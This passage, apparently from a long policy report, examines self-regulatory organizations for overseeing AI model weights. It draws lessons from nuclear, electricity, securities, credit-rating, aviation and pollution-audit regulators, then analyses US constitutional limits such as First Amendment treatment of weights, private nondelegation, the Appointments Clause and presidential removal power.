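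A related proposal, sometimes called private governance, would make joining a private body voluntary and reward members with protection from lawsuits. If the body lost its government certification because of one member's carelessness, every member would lose that protection, so members would have a reason to watch one another. Thomas doubts this would work for a specialized body with only a few members, because they would put too little pressure on one another.

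California's SB 813 resembles both ideas. The bill would set up a state commission to license "independent verification organizations". A developer could ask one of them to check its models and get some protection from liability in return. Developers would have no direct role in writing the standards, which avoids a conflict of interest but, in Thomas's view, loses their expertise.

The liability protection could appeal especially to open-weight developers, who may worry about lawsuits over copies they no longer control. This protection is a much better incentive than the Manhattan Institute's antitrust exemption, which would matter mostly to the largest labs. But a developer that expected its model to fail could skip verification. The protection would also need to lapse if the developer hid a dangerous test result.

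Thomas described SB 813 as pending in April 2026. California's two-year legislative session ended that year, so a bill that hadn't passed would have to start again. In mid-September Gadinis wrote that the state had "registered the inspectors" the week before, but he didn't name the law and may have meant a different one. The state's interest in outside checks has continued. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that new California proposals in November included independent monitors for AI labs and emergency shutdowns. Shutdowns, like suspensions, would help mainly with closed models.

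### Secrets, public trust and weak tests

FINRA examines firms' accounts and conduct, and what it finds rarely helps anyone build a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI evaluator, by contrast, would soon make discoveries that were themselves national security secrets. Its early access to every leading developer's models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The body might stop serving the public if intelligence agencies took control to protect it, but without their involvement it might overlook dangerous abilities that a foreign government would then find first.

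The CFR article suggests a compromise. A small group with security clearance would use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government wouldn't write them. The public would see ratings, the developer would also get confidential findings, and only officials and cleared staff would see the most dangerous details. The body should set these limits before its first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without clear limits. An SRO could reduce the risk of theft by testing models on the developers' own computers. Theft is also less of a worry for weights the developer plans to publish anyway, unless the test shows that they shouldn't be published.

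Public trust may be harder to win. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues that they can't replace public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, makes a similar case for decisions that serve the public interest. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five large developers and found that their proposals varied and lacked clear rules. They note that some competitors, advocates and governments have objected to the companies' recent calls for regulation.

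Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least make them argue in public. This is a fair point about a supervised SRO with published rules and a comment period, but it doesn't apply to the three developers' new body, which has no supervisor.

Foreign governments have less reason to trust an American industry body, and Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public interest groups. They also want the SRO to study effects on privacy and other rights, since a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear would seem remote from most people's concerns. Allied seats are a good idea because Britain and others have useful evidence about open-weight models. But making the SRO responsible for every social effect of AI looks like a mistake, because privacy regulators already exist and a body that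 can delay releases should have few grounds for doing so.

The last criticism is that nobody knows how to measure the risk well enough. Models quickly reach top scores on the tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's procedures, monitor them continuously, and describe the early results as provisional.

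Continuous monitoring of the developer is sensible for closed models, but it would miss most of what changes after open weights are published. The published file stays the same, so a test of it remains accurate about what it measured. But people modify copies and connect the model to new tools, and the other models available for comparison change. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) should test both the original model and a version that experts have tried to make more dangerous, then state how confident it is in the result. Weak tests would be a problem under any overseer, so they are not much of a reason to prefer a government agency to an SRO.

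### The hospital model under an SRO

If the hospital company were a member of an SRO with legal powers, it would have to submit the weights before publishing them. The SRO's staff would test the model with its refusals removed and after fine-tuning on virology papers, and government specialists could compare the results with secret information about threats. If the model failed, the SRO could delay publication, and the company could appeal to the supervisor and then to a court. Meanwhile, the company could sell hospitals monitored access if the closed version passed separate tests. But a company that makes one useful medical model might well fall below Thomas's threshold and so not be a member. The registry could stop hospitals from deploying the published model until it passed, but couldn't stop anyone from downloading it at home. To cover this company, a law would have to require the virology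 test for developers of any size, have the supervisor set the limit, and allow the supervisor to block publication itself. An SRO could supply the experts to run the test.

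## What the record of other industries shows

Nobody has yet run an SRO for AI, so the best evidence on how one would perform comes from other industries. This evidence is biased toward failure, because scandals lead to official reports while prevented disasters usually leave no record. But it can still test whether, for example, rival companies will police one another or a public agency will catch what a private body misses.

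### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was already responsible for inspecting it. By the end of the year, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hold one another to higher standards than the law required. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experts borrowed from other companies. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. The industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

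The companies had good reason to be strict, since another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Insurance alone was a much weaker incentive. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single airliner.

INPO's influence also depended on the NRC. INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

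American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same years, and owners make more money from a plant that runs reliably.

AI developers share a reputation too, and a disaster traced to one company's weights could bring harsh rules for all of them. But Alibaba has little reason to protect the reputation of American developers. Reactors, unlike model weights, are also impossible to hide and need a license to operate. Koonin (2026) argues in a Hoover Institution paper that the difficulty of verifying what AI developers are doing makes enforcement fundamentally different from that for earlier technologies with military uses.

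### Electricity rules before and after they became binding

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast in 1965. For decades, its reliability rules were voluntary. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault disabled the control room's alarms. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators from the two countries found that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had violated several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no authority to fine it.

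In 2005, Congress made reliability standards for the electric grid compulsory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The first 83 took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, recommends the same arrangement for AI developers. It opposes putting duties only on the banks and hospitals that use AI, which it compares to regulating drivers but not carmakers.

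The country had no blackout on the scale of 2003's in the next 20 years, but this is weak evidence that compulsory rules work. If such blackouts happened at random about once every 38 years, the gap between 1965 and 2003, the chance of 20 years without one would be e^(−20/38), or about 59%, even with no improvement.

Winter preparation is a better test, because NERC left it voluntary for longer. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power plants in Texas and caused rolling blackouts. FERC and NERC recommended protecting plants against the cold, and NERC then issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021, a worse storm froze equipment again. More than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A binding winter standard took effect only in 2023.

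This is good evidence against relying on voluntary standards for weights, since the companies had a specific warning and ten years to act on it. It is also a reason for caution about SROs, since NERC had legal powers throughout that decade and didn't use them for this risk. Power companies could at least repair their plants after 2021, which a developer can't do with published weights.

### Stock dealers who all profited from the same practice

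American securities law originally gave stock exchanges and dealers a lot of freedom to police themselves. Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules in 1975. A Cato Institute article on a possible FINRA for AI describes the SEC as moving from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Cato is a libertarian think tank, but the article concedes that some of this increase in federal power was justified.

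Closer supervision didn't prevent the odd-eighths scandal. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. As a result, the smallest gap between the buying and selling prices of those stocks was usually 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250 when $125 might have been enough.

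Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and dealers in several of the largest stocks began using odd eighths almost immediately. In 1996 the SEC found that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police its members. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. Thomas points out that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

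The association was bad at stopping a practice that benefited most of its dealers. Closed developers writing rules for open-weight competitors would have a similar conflict of interest. Outsiders caught the dealers because they could study the prices. An AI body should likewise publish enough of its test results and decisions for outsiders to notice whether it treats open models more harshly than closed ones with the same scores.

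### Rating agencies paid by the companies they rated

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Investors took a triple-A rating to mean that a security was almost risk-free. The official commission on the crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's gave this rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

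Rating agencies rated many securities too highly partly because they depended on the banks that paid them, but their models were also wrong. The models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and when prices did fall, thousands of apparently separate loans went bad together. Honest agencies using those models would still have overrated many securities.

Government rules made credit rating agencies' mistakes more damaging by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. A law that let developers publish any model with a private evaluator's certificate would create a similar danger, because hosts and hospitals might stop checking models themselves. Risk is probably also harder to measure in AI than in finance. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, argues that financial regulators understand the types of risk in their industry, while AI has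 many that nobody has identified.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the liberal Roosevelt Institute, bases his case for public oversight of AI on the lessons of financial crises. He worries about rules that entrench a few large companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", but not a substitute for one.

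The ratings and odd-eighths cases support Steele on the need for public oversight, and even INPO needed the NRC's power to close a plant. Steele's "small" is harder to justify, because INPO does much of the detailed work on how to run a reactor safely, and an AI body could usefully do as much of the testing. The size of that body's role matters less than whether a public authority can check its work and overrule it.

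### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, supervised by an FAA office of about 45.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that employees had misled the FAA about the software.

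In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing certification staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The staff acted for the government but depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Experts on loan from AI developers could face similar pressure.

The FAA made a serious mistake of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

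A certificate for a model would therefore need to expire if the developer changed the model before release, the way Boeing changed MCAS. An evaluator should compare the hash of the tested files with the hash of the files the developer wants to publish, which is much easier than checking an airplane. But the FAA was able to ground every 737 MAX in the country for 20 months. Nobody could halt the use of published weights like that, so delegating the decision to a developer's own staff would be even riskier for open models than for aircraft.

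### Failures by public regulators

The NRC, which had the power to close Peach Bottom, nearly failed to prevent a disaster in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse and drafted an order to shut it by December 31. The agency let the owner, a FirstEnergy subsidiary, keep running it until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid, leaving a lining about a centimeter thick to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. Neither the NRC nor INPO's inspectors had found the hole. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced the delay.

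Offshore drilling had an even weaker public regulator. The Minerals Management Service both inspected oil rigs and collected the government's royalties from them, so the money it raised depended on the companies it was supposed to restrain. It had approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that discussed protecting walruses, which don't live there. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government later split the agency's duties among three bodies. A presidential commission recommended an independent safety regulator, along with an industry institute similar to INPO.

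In the Bernard Madoff fraud, the private and public overseers both failed. Madoff pretended to trade shares for clients and paid those who withdrew money with deposits from others. Clients had lost close to $20 billion of their own money by the time he confessed in December 2008. FINRA, the private overseer, examined Madoff's brokerage firm but later argued that it had no authority over the investment advice business where the fraud took place. The SEC did have authority, and its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators the number of the account that should have held the shares. He expected to be caught, but they never used the number to check the trades.

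Thomas thinks another Madoff would find it harder to hide among a dozen AI developers than among thousands of brokers. That seems right for secret misconduct, but the SEC already had Madoff's name and a detailed explanation of the fraud. Having few members to oversee doesn't help if the inspectors can't understand the evidence or don't want to act on it. FINRA created a whistleblower office after the scandal, and an AI overseer would need one from the start, preferably with someone required to answer each serious complaint.

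These failures make it hard to argue that public oversight is enough by itself. They also suggest that the office that tests weights shouldn't be responsible for promoting American AI companies, and that officials who allow a release despite a bad test result should give written reasons. Neither precaution requires handing oversight to a private body.

### A randomized trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

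The cases so far can't separate the effect of an overseer's structure from everything else that was happening at the time, but a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat could. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants.

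Since 1996, a court had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator a report. A thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($850), but plants reported paying only about 24,000 on average, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

The sample consisted of 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile makers. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked like this:

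1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, so the plant couldn't reward a favorable report.
3. Technical experts, usually from engineering colleges, repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how accurate their reports were.

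About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent independent teams to measure pollution at plants in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in that range when experts rechecked | 19% | 14% |
| Average organic pollution in wastewater at the end | About 300 mg per liter | About 150 mg per liter |
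| Average smoke particles at the end (legal limit 150) | Over 250 | Under 200 |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system evidently invented many readings that narrowly passed. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, says in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. Plants also polluted less, but the average reduction across all pollutants was about a fifth of a standard deviation, smaller than the wastewater result suggests.

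The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants received random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. Some plants in both groups never submitted reports, often without punishment. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms cost about $580 per plant each year and reduced pollution by an amount worth $7,275, but they considered the comparison too uncertain to prove a net benefit. Gujarat acted on the results. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, its revised rules of January 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks.

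Duflo and colleagues also tested more direct public oversight. They randomly selected about half of a larger group of 961 plants for extra government inspections, which raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections per plant a year. Official citations for violations more than doubled, but costly penalties hardly increased, and the preliminary results showed no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated reduction was about half as large as the one from better audits, so more inspections may have helped a little.

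Better audits could work only if plants expected the regulator to act on them. The equivalent for model weights would be an overseer that assigns evaluators, pays them from a common fund and can delay a release after a bad result. The evaluation clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could assign and pay the evaluators, but a public authority would have to hold the power to delay releases.

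Other industries have resisted giving up the choice of who evaluates them. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, so that banks couldn't choose the most generous one. The final Dodd-Frank law replaced the immediate requirement with a study, and the SEC never created the board.

Random assignment would also be less effective with few evaluators. If only three laboratories could run a good virology test, each would expect to test the same developers' models again and might want to stay on good terms with them. Virology scores are also harder to check than pollution readings. Two teams can measure smoke with the same instruments and compare the results with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model would help a beginner.

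Experts would also have to recheck more reports. If they recheck 20% of reports and always recognize a false one, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of getting caught. An evaluator who falsifies only one has a 20% chance, and that one report could be enough to put dangerous weights online permanently. For the hospital model, a second laboratory should therefore repeat the virology test before publication. The overseer should choose both laboratories, and the common fund should pay them regardless of their results.

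## What the US Constitution allows each kind of body to do

Even if an overseer chose its laboratories fairly, a developer barred from publishing its weights could sue within days. The developer might argue that publishing weights is speech, that a private body can't exercise government power, or that Congress never gave the overseeing agency authority over AI models.

These objections apply only to the government and private bodies that use its power. Hugging Face can refuse to carry the hospital model for any reason, because the Constitution doesn't limit purely private decisions. That changes if officials force the decision. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution, and the Supreme Court treated this as censorship. A quiet threat to a model host could be unconstitutional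 for the same reason. The government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 came close to this kind of coercion, but OpenAI complied instead of challenging it in court.

### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment forbids "abridging the freedom of speech". The government needs little more than a sensible reason to restrict weights if they aren't speech, but has to justify the restriction with evidence if they are. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech.

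The closest precedents involve export rules for encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a license to export this software, and it counted posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The panel didn't decide whether the machine-readable version is also speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Because the opinion was withdrawn, later courts may find *Bernstein* persuasive but don't have to follow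 it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he needed a license to export the electronic version of a textbook chapter containing code, but not the printed version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, so the court said the government could restrict it if the restriction passes intermediate scrutiny, which means that it serves an important purpose other than suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than that purpose requires.

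A year later, another appeals court applied similar reasoning to a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order banning a website from posting it, even though copies had already spread widely.

Weights look less like speech than source code does. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Researchers do learn things from weights, but people don't read them to find out what the developers think.

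An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are made from human expression and imitate it, so they have a good claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that a model's output is speech and not conduct. But it is hard to say whose speech it is. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. The article still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

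Users' rights may be a better basis for protection than developers' rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) includes a right to information in its argument. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans who want to download Alibaba's Qwen models could make a similar claim, even though Alibaba has no First Amendment rights in China. The government would cite the court's January 2025 decision to uphold the law forcing TikTok's sale. But that decision relied on the app's collection of Americans' data, and a downloaded model needn't send any data to China.

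If courts protect weights at all, intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test, but the government's reason for acting could change that. A model that breaks into networks acts directly, so a rule against publishing it resembles the order against the DVD program. Virology advice has an effect only if a person reads it and acts on it, so a rule that blocks the hospital model because of its answers looks more like a rule about content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to those rules, and the government would have to show a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive measure would work. The biology rule could be harder to defend than the hacking rule, even though a pandemic would be worse.

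Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling purpose. The government would find it harder to show that the ban helps, so it would use evidence of marginal risk in its legal defense as well as its policy analysis.

### Orders that stop publication in advance

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

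Mark and Scher distinguish orders like these from licensing systems, which courts allow more readily if the procedure is fair. They think a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing weights would count as licensing. Secrecy rules for AI research would face the tougher standard, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An agency might therefore be able to delay the release of the hospital model's weights but not the publication of a paper explaining how the company trained it.

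Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, and other decisions require clear standards. Applied to weights, they would look something like this:

1. The law lists specific grounds for blocking a release.
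2. The agency has a short, fixed time to decide.
3. If the agency wants to block the release for longer, it has to go to court and prove its case.
4. The court rules quickly.

The court has relaxed some of these requirements for licenses that have nothing to do with content, but including them all would give the law a decent chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech. It would only slightly inconvenience the government, even if courts decide that they aren't.

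The protections need one adjustment for open weights. The law should let a judge extend the hold for a few days or weeks while considering the case. Otherwise, if the agency's time runs out before a judge has read the evidence, the company could publish, and a later ruling for the government would be useless.

The commenters who raised speech concerns with NTIA in 2024 made claims of varying strength. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) applies the First Amendment to limits on using open models as well as on publishing them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) made the more modest point that the government might need to tailor its policies to satisfy the amendment.

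### Tests, disclosures and rules on use

A rule that requires only a test is much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one that requires approval. The hospital company would have to run the virology evaluation and give the agency the results, but it could then publish the weights whatever the score. A court would probably see this as ordinary safety regulation that briefly delays publication.

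Requiring a company to hand over unpublished weights raises a property question. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could require a pesticide maker to submit secret data before selling a product, but might owe the company compensation if it revealed data it had promised to keep confidential. A testing law should therefore say who may see the weights and for what purpose. This matters less for a company that plans to publish its weights, unless the test leads it to withhold them.

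The First Amendment also limits disclosure rules, because they make a company speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a rule requires plain facts about a product, such as a warning on a label, and stricter when it requires the company to discuss a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A rule that makes a developer publish a model's score on a virology test therefore looks much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that makes it explain whether the model is politically biased.

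Rules on use are the least exposed to constitutional challenge, because they regulate activities such as medicine or lending rather than the weights. Criminal law also avoids much of the speech problem by focusing on intent. Federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it that way. A company that publishes weights for everyone would rarely have that intent or knowledge.

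### Private bodies that make binding rules

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't simply hand its power to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Congress then passed a version in which boards of producers only proposed prices and a public commission approved them, and the court upheld it in 1940.

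FINRA and NERC follow the second model, as does the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. Congress created the Authority in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the Authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's summary of the litigation, all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

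The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search, fine and seek injunctions in court. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law for the second time in December 2025. Chief Judge Sutton reasoned that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement of the law" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). Under this view, an agency that can rewrite the rules can also control how a private body enforces them.

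The Fifth Circuit (2026) again struck down the enforcement provisions in June. It reasoned that reviewing a penalty afterwards isn't real control over the investigation that led to it. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* didn't change the Fifth Circuit's view. That decision upheld a telephone subsidy program run with a private administrator's help, because the administrator only advised the agency and remained under its control.

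The Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement. In May, Oklahoma and other challengers asked it to hear the Sixth Circuit case (Drummond, West and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The federal government answered on August 28, after several extensions (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026, Supreme Court docket). *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private body that proposes rules and assists the FTC, which is close to the arrangement the Supreme Court accepted in 1940. Meanwhile, the Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold.

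FINRA has a better defense than the horseracing body. The Fifth Circuit noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules directly, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC has no such powers over the horseracing body. But FINRA has also lost in court over enforcement. It tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA had to wait until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time to ask for a review had passed. The court let the rest of FINRA's case against Alpine continue.

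An SRO for AI could probably write tests for an agency to approve, inspect its members and recommend penalties. The arrangement would be much harder to defend under the Constitution if the SRO could shut down a developer before the agency reviewed the case. The agency should have all the powers the SEC has over FINRA, and should also approve serious penalties before they take effect.

If an SRO wrongly stops the company from publishing the hospital model's weights, the supervising agency can reverse that decision a month later, but it can't undo a wrongful approval once the weights are public. The agency would therefore need notice of approvals as well as refusals, and a few days to step in before publication. The litigation has focused on people punished by a private body, but the public also needs protection from a private body that is too lenient.

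The SRO's fees could also be challenged in court. Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, challenged a bill of about $2 million from the horseracing program. In April 2026 a district court found the fee formula, which charged more for races with bigger prizes, "arbitrary and capricious". Congress could avoid some of these challenges by writing an AI body's fee formula into the law.

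### The Appointments Clause objection

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes a more sweeping argument, that FINRA itself is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that made this case in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The Appointments Clause says how people become officers of the United States. The president nominates the most important ones and the Senate confirms them, and Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones.
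2. Anyone who exercises real federal power has to be such an officer.
3. FINRA's staff examine brokers, write rules and enforce federal securities law.
4. Nobody appointed them in any of these ways.
5. So FINRA's structure violates the Constitution.

Defenders of FINRA would dispute the second step. The clause covers people who hold government positions, and FINRA is a private corporation whose directors the government doesn't choose. If the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, properly appointed officials hold the final power and FINRA only assists them. The same defense has mostly succeeded for private rulemaking, but here too it is weaker for enforcement, where FINRA does a great deal before the SEC gets involved.

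The defense also limits how an AI body could choose its board. In 2002, Congress created a board to oversee accountants and had the SEC appoint its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides agreed that this board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the court struck down some of its members' protection from dismissal. Government appointments would make an AI body more accountable but also make it look less private.

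Morgan's argument would upset a system that Congress set up for stockbrokers in 1938, and judges are usually reluctant to do that. The system's age is weak protection, though, as the Supreme Court showed in June 2026 when it overruled a precedent from 1935.

### Who the president can fire

That precedent had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. By law, the president could remove the FTC's five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without claiming any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the protection was unconstitutional, because the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president.

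The decision probably applies well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers the court treated as executive: issuing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. A commission that licensed model weights would need at least one of these powers. Dozens of existing agencies have similar removal protections, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises NERC. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will change more from one president to the next.

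The Federal Reserve is different because of its history, which an AI commission would not share. In a separate ruling the same day, a Fed governor kept her seat because the administration hadn't let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

A private board has more protection from the president, which is why Mark Thomas prefers one. The president can't dismiss FINRA's directors, and the SEC can remove one only after a hearing and for reasons listed in the law. But a president who can fire SEC commissioners can appoint people willing to look for such reasons. Courts also want the agency to control the private body more closely, and the president now has more control over the agency. If courts accepted Morgan's argument, the directors would count as federal officers and lose most of their protection.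 A private board is probably still better protected than a public commission, though by less than its supporters hope.

Congress can also protect how a commission makes decisions, instead of protecting its members from being fired. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority to approve an action. The effect on weights would depend on what happens if the commission can't act. Suppose a president fires three of five commissioners, leaving too few to act, and doesn't replace them. Developers couldn't publish weights if the law required the commission's approval, but they could if the law let them publish unless the commission objected.

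A laboratory that only tests models may be easier to protect. The court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it did not rule out bodies that have none. A laboratory that measured and reported virology scores, without giving orders to anyone, would have a reasonable claim to be such a body. That claim would be much weaker if the laboratory could force developers to hand over weights. Congress could instead give that power to an agency, which would pass the weights to the laboratory.

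### What Congress has to spell out

None of these bodies can act without authority from Congress. From 1984 to 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of any ambiguous law it was in charge of. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. If the Commerce Department argued that an old export law covers remote use of a model, a court would consider the argument but wouldn't have to defer to it.

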